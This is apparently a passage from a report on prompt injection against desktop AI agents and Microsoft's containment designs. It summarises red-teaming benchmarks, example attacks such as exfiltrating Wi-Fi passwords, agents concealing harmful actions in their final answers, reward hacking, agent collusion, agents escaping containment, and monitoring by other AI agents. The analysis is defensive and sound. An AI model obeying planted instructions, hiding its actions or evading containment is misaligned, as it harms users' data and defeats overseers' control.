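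So the average rate may be a poor guide to Maria's risk. If sorting her Downloads folder resembles the weak scenario, her risk is many times the average, and if not, it may be close to zero. She has no way of knowing which. This matters less to an attacker with a large mailing list, because at an average rate of 1%, one PDF sent to a million people whose agents open it would succeed about 10,000 times, whether or not the failures cluster.

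### What the 2025 tests found

OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, adds safety tests to OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that agents perform on a virtual machine. The tests cover misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the agent itself. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) points out that OS-Harm's browser can reach the live web, which is risky during an attack test, and that a language model judges the results, so planted text could mislead the judge as well as the agent.

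RedTeamCUA combines an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine with private copies of websites for shared file storage, forum discussion and workplace chat. The researchers paired nine harmless requests, such as installing a program, with 24 attacks, and worded each request and each attack in two ways, producing 864 test cases. Attackers could plant text only where a site's ordinary users can write, and the text typically claimed that the harmful step was necessary for the job. Scripts then checked the machine to see whether the harm had occurred.

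In the main test, the researchers placed each agent directly in front of the planted text and counted an attack as successful if any of three tries worked. Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against GPT-4o and 42.9% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's Operator had the lowest rate, at 7.6%, but only with a user who stops the attack whenever Operator asks for confirmation. With a user who always agrees, the rate was 30.9%. The second figure may be closer to ordinary use, since most testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code approved a plainly dangerous command.

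Attacks that deleted or altered something often succeeded because they needed only a short command, while stealing a file took more steps. No agent completed a theft through the file-storage site or the forum, although some tried in most cases. Through the chat service, thefts succeeded in up to a third of cases. An early-2025 agent was therefore probably more likely to damage Maria's files than to steal them, but only because such agents struggled to complete tasks with more steps.

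Better agents lost that protection. Liao and colleagues ran 50 of the most successful attacks from the start of the task, so the agent had to reach the planted text on its own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell for half of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell for 83% of the 46 it was scored on. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 50%, a lower rate than Opus 4.5, because it recognised the attack in 25 of the 50 cases. These were the hardest cases in the benchmark, so the percentages are not estimates of everyday risk.

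Operator's result in that harder test was 10%. Its injection check, which flags the attacks it recognises, stopped 30 attacks, while its ordinary requests for permission stopped three. This is a reason to be wary of relying on approval prompts, even with a user who responds perfectly.

Additional defences did little. The better of two detection methods found only 30% of the injections, and a system prompt telling the agent to watch for attacks left success rates near 50%. More specific user instructions reduced the risk, but a request like "Sort my Downloads folder" is very vague.

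### Results from 2026

Newer tests used stronger models and, in some cases, attackers who could improve their attacks over many attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In some scenarios, agents operated small web interfaces through screenshots. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, used an automated attacker on simulated versions of more than 50 services and systems, including Windows. Seip and colleagues adapted 65 RedTeamCUA tasks for models available in October 2026.

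| Test | Agent or model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, computer use | All models tested | 3.13% of attempts |
| Dziemian and colleagues, computer use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1% of attempts |
| Dziemian and colleagues, computer use | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.2% of attempts |
| Chen and colleagues, Windows | Eight agent and model combinations | 2.1% to 14.7% of tasks |
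| Chen and colleagues, file system | The same eight | 6.8% to 59.5% of tasks |
| Anthropic, computer use, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning | 7.14% of attempts |
| Anthropic, computer use, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning | 0.54% of attempts |
| Seip and colleagues, adapted RedTeamCUA | GPT-5.6-Luna | 38.5% of tasks, one run each |
| Seip and colleagues, adapted RedTeamCUA | Qwen3.8-27B | 46.2% of tasks, in at least one of three runs |

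These percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tests count different things. The competition counts every attempt, including an attacker's first drafts. Chen and colleagues let their attacker refine each attack against one agent, using GPT-5.1, and then tried the finished attacks on the others. An attacker who had practised on the target agent itself might do better.

Opus 4.5's results depended heavily on the test. It was the most robust model in the competition, with an attack success rate of 0.5% across all settings, but it did worst of all on RedTeamCUA's 50 hard cases. This is partly because those cases were chosen for having worked on other agents. They also involved users who had asked the agent to follow advice it found online, which made the planted text a plausible part of the job. A claim that an agent resists 99% of attacks means very little without details of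 what was tested, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims specify the model and harness versions, the agent's permissions and the exact trust boundary.

Among Anthropic's models, the improvement is large. In a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards. None succeeded with auto mode, which checks both incoming content and the agent's actions. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is optimistic, though the article also cites OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. If the 129 scenarios are a fair sample, a perfect score still doesn't rule out attackers being able to break about 2% of similar scenarios. Anthropic also ran this test on its own product.

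Tests by Seip and colleagues offer some outside support. They tried ten attacks that they considered hard on Anthropic's models with the default safety checks on. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to someone whose email address resembled a colleague's. Ten cases can't establish a low failure rate. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to send the report and only the recipient was wrong, so a user who glanced at an approval prompt could easily miss the error.

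Other companies' models did worse in a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic reports. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the Luna version. Luna's high figure in the table doesn't represent the best OpenAI model of that generation, but companies often run agents on cheaper models, and a user may not know which one is operating the PC.

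### Harm that the user doesn't see

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave a final answer that didn't reveal it. This condition is especially relevant to Maria, because if the agent reports that it sorted her folder as she asked, she has little reason to look further.

Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In roughly half of those, its answer also passed the test for concealment and met any other conditions the scenario set. For Opus 4.5, about 24% of the attempts in which it performed the harmful action also met these conditions. So agents quite often revealed what they had done, which helps somewhat, but the user finds out only after the harm is done. Because they exclude these cases, the competition's success rates understate how often agents obeyed.

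The competition's attackers had advantages too, because they could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for a single turn of an agent's work, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. A stranger who sends Maria a PDF would usually have to guess what she will ask the agent to do with it, but "sort this" and "summarise this" are fairly safe guesses. One attack template in the competition also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes.

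Chen and colleagues also found that some agents carried out a harmful action and only then refused to do it, probably because they had requested several actions at once. A refusal in the final answer would reassure Maria even though the action had already happened. This timing problem is easier to fix than the model's judgement, because the harness can check each action before performing it.

### Keeping the planted text away from the planner

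All these results concern agents whose main model reads the hostile text and has to resist it. Seip and colleagues propose a design called SA-CUA that avoids this. A planning model decides what to do and issues the clicks, but it sees a screenshot with everything blacked out except what there is reason to trust. A second model can read the whole screen but can't act, and it can answer only in a form the planner has specified, such as a date, an email address or a choice from a list.

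In Maria's case, the planner might have the PDF classified as an invoice, a ticket or something else. The planted text could influence that classification, so the worst result would probably be a PDF in the wrong folder. It could not add "send the tax return to this address" to the planner's instructions, because the planted text would never reach the planner.

The difficult part is deciding what to trust on a screen that shows an app's own buttons next to a stranger's text. SA-CUA uses the accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that screen readers also use. Software first removes the elements' text, and a language model then writes rules about which elements are safe to show, based on their type and position. An attacker's text therefore can't influence the rules. When the planner needs a value from untrusted text, the system independently works out what the value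 should be and then checks for a match. A file downloaded from the internet, like Maria's PDF, counts as untrusted.

No attack in the study's test suites succeeded against SA-CUA. On the adapted RedTeamCUA tasks, it completed 86.2% of the users' requests with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 95.4% for the unprotected agent. The gap was larger on ordinary work. With the same model, SA-CUA completed 30.6% of a small set of OSWorld tasks, compared with 58.3% without protection, and about half of another set, compared with 90.9%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many with caching.

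SA-CUA also doesn't guarantee confidentiality, so the agent might still post private information somewhere public by mistake. It is a research system for Linux and would need adapting to Windows. Still, the result is encouraging because it suggests a design can stop planted text from determining an agent's actions, which accounts and sessions can't do. The same idea underlies Microsoft's FIDES, from which SA-CUA takes its policy checks.

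### What the results mean for the agent workspace

None of these tests ran an agent in the agent workspace, so their percentages are not failure rates for it. The results are still relevant to agents there. The chance of harm is the chance that an agent obeys planted text multiplied by the chance that it can then carry out the instructions, and Microsoft's containment reduces only the second.

How much the layers help depends on the attack. Several RedTeamCUA attacks used administrator commands, such as deleting a protected system folder or stopping a system service. An agent account has no administrator rights, so the Windows equivalents should fail however often the model follows the injected instructions. But that restriction would not stop an attack that deletes a file from Documents or sends it out once Maria had given her consent. For those harms, RedTeamCUA's attempt rate is more useful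 than its success rate. With a user who always agreed, Operator attempted the attack 47.8% of the time and succeeded 30.9% of the time. The two rates should converge as agents become more skilled.

The Windows results from Chen and colleagues seem the closest match, but their agents worked mainly through MCP tools, so the setup resembles agent connectors more than an agent that clicks. One example attack hid text in an image and got the agent to send saved Wi-Fi passwords to an outsider. That attack would work in the agent workspace only if the agent account could read the passwords, which can't be determined from the success rates. Attacks succeeded less often on Windows than on the file system, but the tasks and attacks were different, so this doesn't show that Windows is safer.

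To settle the question, a test would need to run Copilot Actions in the workspace with its default permissions and attempt each of the four harms. It would also need to report how much ordinary work the agent completed, because an agent that refused every task would avoid these harms but be useless to Maria.

### Attacks on other Copilot products

Researchers have successfully attacked other Microsoft assistants, though these are contained differently from Windows agents. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (January 2026) described Reprompt, an attack found by the security firm Varonis. It took one click on a link and continued after the user had closed the chat. The researchers obtained the user's name, location and details from past Copilot conversations, and security software on company PCs did not detect the theft.

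Harper reports in *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed* that Microsoft learned of the flaw on 31 August 2025 and patched it on 13 January 2026. The flaw affected Copilot Personal but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, and neither Varonis nor Microsoft reported any criminal use of it. An agent account would not have helped, because the stolen information was in the assistant's history, not in a file on the PC.

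PromptArmor reported in May 2026 that its attack on another product, Copilot Cowork, had succeeded in five out of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, and the company sells protection against such attacks. But five successes in five independent runs would be unlikely if the attack worked only half the time or less.

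## From agent workspace to execution containers, June to December 2026

At its Ignite conference in November 2025, Microsoft described the agent workspace as in private preview. A year later, it was unclear whether Microsoft still offered the workspace for testing Copilot Actions. In the meantime, the company had built a more general way to contain agents, called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). With MXC, a developer can limit which files and internet addresses an agent's code can reach.

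### What became of Copilot Actions

Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced in 2026 that it was fully releasing, renaming or withdrawing Copilot Actions on Windows. In June, its support page still described the experimental agentic features setting. The post that introduced MXC that month refers to Microsoft's earlier principles for agents but mentions neither Copilot Actions nor the agent workspace. In October, IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* still called agent workspaces experimental and distinguished them from MXC.

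The most likely explanation is that the agent never left preview. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security*, also from October, says Microsoft had "pulled back on surface-level AI integration in Windows 11". That would fit this explanation, but the article doesn't mention Copilot Actions. Microsoft may also have moved the work to the "local actions" it announced for Copilot that autumn. These cover some of the same jobs, such as tidying the Downloads folder, but nothing confirms that they replaced the older agent.

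It is also unclear whether Copilot Actions uses MXC. IlSoftware.it lists the products that supported MXC at its release, and Copilot Actions isn't among them. The list does include GitHub Copilot, but that is a separate assistant for programmers. Maria therefore can't assume that MXC made her agent any safer.

### A policy the agent can't change

Microsoft introduced MXC at its Build conference on 2 June 2026. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the operating system itself has to provide containment, identity and management for agents.

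A developer writes a policy in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The policy lists what a piece of code may use, such as certain folders and network destinations. MXC checks the request, sets up a container and starts the code inside it. If the code tries to open a file outside the policy, the container should block the attempt.

The code can't widen its own access, because the policy is outside its control. Microsoft's release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent may change the site's files but may only read the server's configuration. If the model tries to change the configuration as the quickest way to finish the job, the attempt should fail.

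CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) gives a sample policy based on Microsoft's documentation. The policy lets code read the files in the folder where it starts but not change them. The code may not open network connections and has 30 seconds to finish.

A policy for sorting Maria's Downloads folder could be nearly as short. It would let the agent read and change files only in Downloads, and it would block the internet. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* suggests almost the same rules for organising photos, allowing access to the Pictures folder and blocking the network to prevent uploads.

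Developers also decide whether to put the whole agent in a container or only a plugin, a tool or code that a model has written. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup for programmers in which the agent runs in the user's session, and its tool calls and code can run inside containers. The 2025 design instead moved the whole agent out of the user's session. The programmers' setup can still be safe if every action the model can take goes through a container, but the policy doesn't restrict any tool that the developer leaves out, such as a function that sends email.

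### Four kinds of container

The same policy format works with several kinds of container. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four at the October release:

| Container | What separates the agent's code | Typical use | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Limits on what one program can reach, within the user's environment | Code a model has just written | Released for Windows 11, macOS and Linux |
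| Session | A separate account, desktop and clipboard | Long jobs and work in apps | Released, Windows only |
| WSL | A Linux environment on Windows | Linux programming tools | Released, Windows only |
| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine with hardware isolation | The riskiest jobs | Experimental |

Process containers are the lightest type. On Windows, they use AppContainer, an existing mechanism for running apps with reduced rights. They suit programmers, who may run an agent's code dozens of times an hour and don't want to wait for another desktop to start. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot used them early on.

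Session containers continue the 2025 design most directly. Each has its own Windows account and desktop, as an agent in the workspace did. In June, Microsoft also said that the account could have a local identity or one from Entra, its identity service, and that Windows would attribute everything in the container to that identity.

The main change is who can use this separation and what rules apply. In 2025, Windows gave an agent in the workspace access to the known folders as a group, but a developer who uses a session container can add file rules for the agent running in it.

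At first, however, session containers couldn't replace the workspace. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026), the first release supported only non-interactive sessions, which presumably ruled out agents that work by looking at the screen and clicking. Microsoft had apparently removed that limit by October, when Clubic described session containers as having a graphical environment where agents could use apps.

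Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) containers run Linux software on Windows PCs. Open Source Watch's *Windows Developers get a Built-In Linux Container Runtime* explains that Windows creates a Linux virtual machine for each container session, with its own virtual disk. An attacker who took over the Linux kernel would therefore still be inside a virtual machine. But Maria's accounting program runs on Windows, so WSL containers wouldn't help an agent that has to use that program.

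Micro-VMs are meant to provide similar protection with less overhead than a full virtual machine, but they were still experimental in October. Developers who wanted a virtual machine for Windows software could also choose Windows Sandbox, which Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) lists among the options. MXC therefore lets developers choose the clean-up after use that critics said the agent workspace lacked.

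The cloud version of this idea, Windows 365 for Agents, was further along. It was generally available by June, but MXC support was still to come. A company could discard a cloud PC after an attack, but it couldn't yet use the same MXC policy to limit what the agent could reach during the job.

### What worked in the preview

The first public code did less than Microsoft's June announcement suggested. The announcement described process containers as restricting access to files and network domains outside the policy. But alongside the code on GitHub, Microsoft listed several parts of this as "not yet supported on Windows", including blocking outgoing connections and filtering them by destination. The preview did support a proxy, an intermediary for network traffic, so a developer could have filtered connections there.

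This was a serious gap, since unrestricted internet access was one of the main weaknesses of the 2025 design. Microsoft's sample code on the same page included a rule against outgoing connections, but the page doesn't explain what happened to that rule on Windows. MXC may have blocked the code from starting, which would have been safe, or started it without the rule, which would have been much worse because the developer would have believed the network was off.

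Windows also didn't yet support a list of forbidden folders. Developers could still list the folders that code was allowed to use, which is usually the better approach because the code can't use a folder they forgot to list. But a list of forbidden folders is useful for exceptions, such as when an agent may use everything in Documents except the tax records. The simplest policy then allows Documents and denies the tax folder.

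Session containers, the part of MXC closest to the agent workspace, were among its least finished parts in June. They required an Insider Preview build of Windows, and developers had to turn on an experimental option to use them.

### The preview notice and the October 2025 promise

Microsoft warned at the top of the code's front page that some policies generated by its tools were "overly permissive" and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Crabbox's *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, the documentation for an outside tool that can run commands through MXC, repeated the warning and told users not to rely on the preview in production.

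Eight months earlier, in 2025, Microsoft had promised to defend the security boundaries beneath the agent workspace, meaning the separations between Windows accounts and sessions. The 2026 notice was about profiles, the sets of rules that MXC applies to a particular piece of code, so it did not contradict that promise.

Strong separation doesn't protect files that the policy lets an agent read. Suppose Maria's agent runs under its own account and the session boundary works perfectly. If an MXC tool generates a policy that opens her whole profile when the job needs only her Downloads folder, the agent can read her tax records even though Windows enforces the policy correctly.

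The notice also let Microsoft change the containers during the preview, when it wasn't ready to commit to defending new code with known faults. A flaw that let any program cross between Windows sessions would presumably still have counted as a vulnerability, because that boundary existed before MXC.

The notice covered every profile, including those for session containers. As a result, a developer who ran an agent in an MXC session in June had a weaker promise from Microsoft about the overall arrangement than the company had given for the agent workspace, even though both used a separate account and session.

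It is unclear whether or when Microsoft removed the notice. A third-party copy of Microsoft's code on GitHub still had it on 11 August, but such copies can lag behind the original. On 11 October, CodeReport Global relayed another security warning from the official repository without mentioning this one, which suggests but doesn't prove that the notice was gone by then.

Microsoft had said it would address the overly permissive policies before making MXC more widely available, so the October release implies it considered them fixed. It is less clear whether the company now promises to treat every container escape as a vulnerability. It wrote in the release announcement that the containment environment "is designed to prevent" an unauthorised change. It presents micro-VMs as the stronger choice for risky work and process containers as the fast one, but that ranking isn't a commitment to defend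 either.

### The October release

MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, along with version 1.0 of the developer kit for Rust, .NET and Node.js. By then, the policy format covered allowed and forbidden folders, permitted network destinations, and access to the clipboard and display. CodeReport Global advises developers to check which rules work with their chosen container, because support varies.

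According to IlSoftware.it, process containers need at least build 26100.9278 of Windows 11 24H2 or build 26200.9278 of 25H2. Session containers need later builds, 26100.9550 or 26200.9550, so they were no longer limited to Insider builds.

Writing a policy takes some trial and error. If it is too strict, the agent can't open a file it needs, and if it is too loose, the container achieves little. Clubic describes three modes that deal with this problem:

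- In enforcement mode, MXC blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow.
- Learning mode blocks the same things and also records each refused attempt in a report.
- Permissive mode records the attempts but lets them go ahead, although other Windows protections still apply.

The reports are available only for process containers on Windows, so a developer who wants to contain an agent that clicks through apps in a session gets less help finding the right rules.

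Permissive mode is useful for testing but dangerous in ordinary use. The repository also has an "audit" option that records what code tries to access, but Spcnet.it and CodeReport Global both warn that this option turns the sandbox off. Developers should use the option only with code they already trust.

A policy based on a recording can also permit access that the agent should never have had. Suppose a developer lets an agent sort a test folder while MXC records every file it opens, and one of the test PDFs contains planted instructions to open tax records. If the agent obeys, the report will list the tax records alongside the files the agent needed. A developer who turns the whole report into a policy would then give the agent permission to open the tax records again.

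### Company controls that had not arrived

In June, Microsoft had written in the present tense that companies "can use Intune policies to require MXC isolation". Some press coverage followed, including Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, which described MXC as integrated with Intune and Entra, and with Defender and Purview, Microsoft's tools for detecting threats and protecting data.

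Important parts of this were still to come at the time of the October announcement. Windows would "soon" let Entra distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing a company's agents, would gain controls for agents on PCs, including ways to manage MXC containers and monitor what the agents did.

Clubic adds that administrators would soon be able to use Intune to set their own limits on process containers, independently of the developer's policy. This would be an improvement on the 2025 controls, which let a company turn agent features on or off but not list the folders or sites that an agent could use. If a developer allowed an agent to connect to any website, Maria's employer could presumably still restrict it to a few.

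Clubic mentions these Intune limits only for process containers. An agent that works on a desktop, as Copilot Actions does, would normally need a session container, so the limits might not apply to it until later.

### Which gaps a good policy closes

An agent's developer can close several of the gaps Microsoft left in 2025 by using MXC and writing a careful policy. The table assumes the chosen container supports the policy's rules and enforces them correctly.

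| Gap in the 2025 design | What a good policy can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on internet destinations | Block the internet, or allow only certain destinations | Data can leave through an allowed destination |
| Consent covered all six known folders | Allow only the folder needed for the job | The agent can misuse files in that folder |
| The agent could change whatever it could read in those folders | Make some folders read-only | Many jobs require changes |
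| Agents could use folders open to all users | Leave those folders out, or forbid them | An allowed app or service may expose the same data |
| One consent gave every connector access to the user's files | Put each connector in its own container | The agent's developer has to set this up |
| The agent shared a kernel with the rest of the PC | Use a virtual machine | The user's apps may not be available there, and micro-VMs are experimental |

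The improvement is large for sorting the Downloads folder. Suppose the stranger's PDF gets the agent to try to send Maria's tax return to an outside address. The agent can't read the return because the policy doesn't include Documents, and it couldn't upload the file anyway because the policy blocks internet access. Both rules work even if neither the model nor Maria notices the attack.

This also reduces the timing problem with consent prompts. Maria still makes her request before the agent reads the PDF, but her request no longer gives the agent access to five other folders. That access is set before the agent reads the attacker's text, so the text can't change what the agent can reach.

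The agent could still delete everything in Downloads or leave a malicious program there for Maria to open. In a similar example from OpenAI, an agent inside the Codex sandbox could add malicious code to a locally installed copy of Prettier, a tool that formats code. If the programmer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save would run the attacker's code outside the sandbox.

A policy writer therefore has to consider which programs will later use the files an agent is allowed to change. By default, Codex protects some obvious files, such as its own settings and the scripts that Git, a system for tracking changes to code, runs automatically. But it can't make every file read-only, because it has to change files to write software.

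Jobs that involve sending something are harder to secure. Suppose Maria asks the agent to total her invoices and email the result to her accountant. The policy has to let the agent read the invoices and connect to her email service. If a planted instruction changes the recipient, the connection still goes to the same service, so the network rule allows it. Stopping this attack would require a check on the recipient, which MXC's file and network rules don't provide.

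CodeReport Global makes a broader version of this point about online services. If an agent has signed in to GitHub, a container can limit its connection to GitHub, but it can't control whether the agent deletes a particular project there. The service has to enforce that limit. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News raised the same issue when Microsoft released MXC.

Someone also has to write the policy, and it probably won't be Maria. To use MXC, she needs an agent whose developer has built it in, since IlSoftware.it notes that it isn't available as an app in the Microsoft Store or a switch in Windows Settings. Even then, it may be optional. In the GitHub Copilot app, for example, users turn on "Sandbox new sessions" for each project.

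A coding agent usually works in one project folder, so sensible default permissions are fairly easy to choose. Codex's standard settings block internet access and changes outside the project, but for convenience they still let the agent read most files the user can read, because programming tools depend on files in many places. OpenAI acknowledges that this can leave passwords for online services readable.

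A general assistant is much harder to write a policy for, because its developer doesn't know whether Maria will ask it to sort photos or book a train. A policy broad enough for both would allow most of what an attacker wants. It would be safer to create a new policy for each request, before the agent has read any outside text. That could work well for simple jobs, but the software would have to interpret Maria's request, and mistakes would either block the job or give the agent too much access.

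### How outsiders judged MXC

The warmest praise came from companies involved in the project. Finance.ua's *Microsoft розгортає нові ШІ-технології на ПК*, which relays a Reuters report, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying MXC will revolutionise how people build and deploy agents. Nvidia had a commercial interest in MXC, having built its own agent software on it, and was selling PC hardware with Microsoft.

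In Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*, Futurum Group analyst Mitch Ashley calls it strategically important that containment becomes part of the operating system. He considers identity the critical element because it ties each action to an agent. That helps with investigations and with setting different rules for different agents. It does less to prevent an attack, since a misled agent still acts under its own identity.

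IlSoftware.it considers MXC technically sounder than relying on written instructions to the model, which is hard to dispute. The article also warns that broad permissions can cancel out much of the benefit and that data the agent is allowed to use remains a problem.

CodeReport Global is the most cautious about the release itself, stressing that general availability isn't a security certification and that the claims about enforcement come from Microsoft. None of these assessments includes an attempt to break out of a container or a measurement of how often MXC stops an attack. Until researchers publish such tests, the case for MXC rests mainly on its design and on the record of the older Windows mechanisms it uses.

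### Frontier models that "cannot be trusted"

About two weeks after the release, Hayete Gallot, the executive vice president of Microsoft Security, gave a much stronger reason for containing agents, writing that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted". Frontier models are the most capable available, including those in Microsoft's own products.

Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'* quotes Gallot's reasons. Developers train models to achieve results, which often leads to reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted. Models also aren't built around an organisation's norms or judgment. Gallot warned that agents may collude with each other to reach their goals "without needing to be compromised", though she did not claim that models are inherently malicious.

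Gallot's statement goes further than Microsoft's 2025 warning, which mentioned hallucinations, where the model makes an error, and cross-prompt injection, where an attacker misleads it. She added the case of an agent that works as trained but still does something its owner would never have approved. Windows Central connected her statement to an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face involving some 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped containment.

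A containment policy that keeps an agent out of Documents works the same way whether the agent tries to open a file because of a planted sentence or because it has found a shortcut. The second possibility makes filters against planted instructions look less adequate, since there may be none to find.

Her colleague Nadim Abdo drew the same conclusion in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*. MXC follows his rule that the controls on a model's access and actions must "sit outside the model", where it can't bypass them.

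Microsoft also proposed "Guardian Agents," which fit the rule less neatly. These AI systems watch other agents, assess their actions before they happen and adjust their permissions. They are part of Project Perception, a security product announced in July that Windows Central described in October as still not widely available. Abdo justifies them by arguing that people can't review agents' actions as fast as agents take them.

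Windows Central's writer reasonably asked who would watch the watchers. If frontier models can't be trusted regardless of where they come from, neither can a frontier model inside a Guardian Agent. That model may also have to read some of the same hostile text as the agent it supervises. Abdo's answer is to surround unpredictable AI systems with fixed controls. Under that arrangement, a Guardian Agent could usefully tighten an agent's permissions, but letting it loosen them beyond a limit set elsewhere would be risky.

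The statement was also advertising. Dutchcowboys' *Microsoft hamert op meer beveiliging tegen AI-agenten* points out that Microsoft profits if companies buy its protection against agents, but agrees that the company has a point. Microsoft also sells agents, so telling customers not to trust them could hurt its own business.

### Finding agents on company PCs

Companies can't apply policies to agents they don't know about. In 2025, administrators worried about finding the PCs where someone had turned on agent features. By May 2026, Agent 365 could discover local agents on Windows, but at first only OpenClaw, with support for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and Claude Code planned.

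Microsoft expanded Defender in October so that, according to Dutchcowboys, it could find up to 60 kinds of agents used for work, including Codex, OpenClaw and Claude Code. It could also limit their access to a company's data and systems, or require an employee to approve risky tasks.

Discovery is useful even before a company has any MXC policies, because an administrator can remove an agent that nobody approved. But a list of known agents will miss a new one or a program that an employee wrote last week. Requiring a person's approval also brings back the problem of people approving requests out of habit, unless Defender sends so few that people still read them.

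### Local actions and the missing detail

Microsoft held its next Ignite conference in San Francisco from 17 to 20 November 2026. Vesti.bg's *Copilot става персонален и умен помощник в Windows* reports that the company presented three additions to Copilot in Windows:

- Local context lets Copilot take account of open files and apps, as well as the state of the PC.
- Local actions let it find, move, copy, organise and rename files when a user asks in ordinary language.
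- Local models let it handle some requests on the PC instead of in the cloud.

Copilot will also be able to scan for the cause of a fault, such as a slow network connection. Head Topics' *Microsoft Copilot Windows 11* describes this scan as read-only, meaning Copilot can examine the system but not change it. The restriction is sensible because the job requires looking in many places.

None of this was ready for the public. Microsoft had outlined the features on 7 October, when T3's *Windows is getting its most significant upgrade in half a decade* reported that they would reach Copilot+ PCs "in the coming months". At Ignite, Microsoft still gave no release date, according to Head Topics.

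The file features sound much like the first jobs Microsoft suggested for Copilot Actions a year earlier, and clearing out a messy Downloads folder is again one of the examples. A stranger's PDF still poses the same risk. Local context could add to that risk, because a hostile document that Maria only has open might also reach the model while she is asking about something else.

It is unknown whether local actions run inside a container. Neither Vesti.bg nor Head Topics mentions MXC, a separate agent account or the agent workspace in connection with them. Exame's *A nova era do Windows* (2026) reports that Copilot will need authorisation before it uses files and recent activity as context. This controls what Copilot may read at the start but doesn't limit what it can do afterwards. Exame also distinguishes between running an AI model on the PC and restricting its actions, so running Copilot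 locally doesn't contain it.

The answer matters less if local actions are limited to a few file functions. Copilot could then put Maria's files in the wrong place or overwrite one of them, but moving and renaming files wouldn't send anything to a stranger. Head Topics complains that users would have to check whether Copilot had moved everything correctly, which might take longer than moving the files by hand. A record of each move and an undo button would help with both mistakes and attacks.

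If Microsoft later lets the same assistant send files or run programs, it will need stronger protection than Maria's own session can offer.
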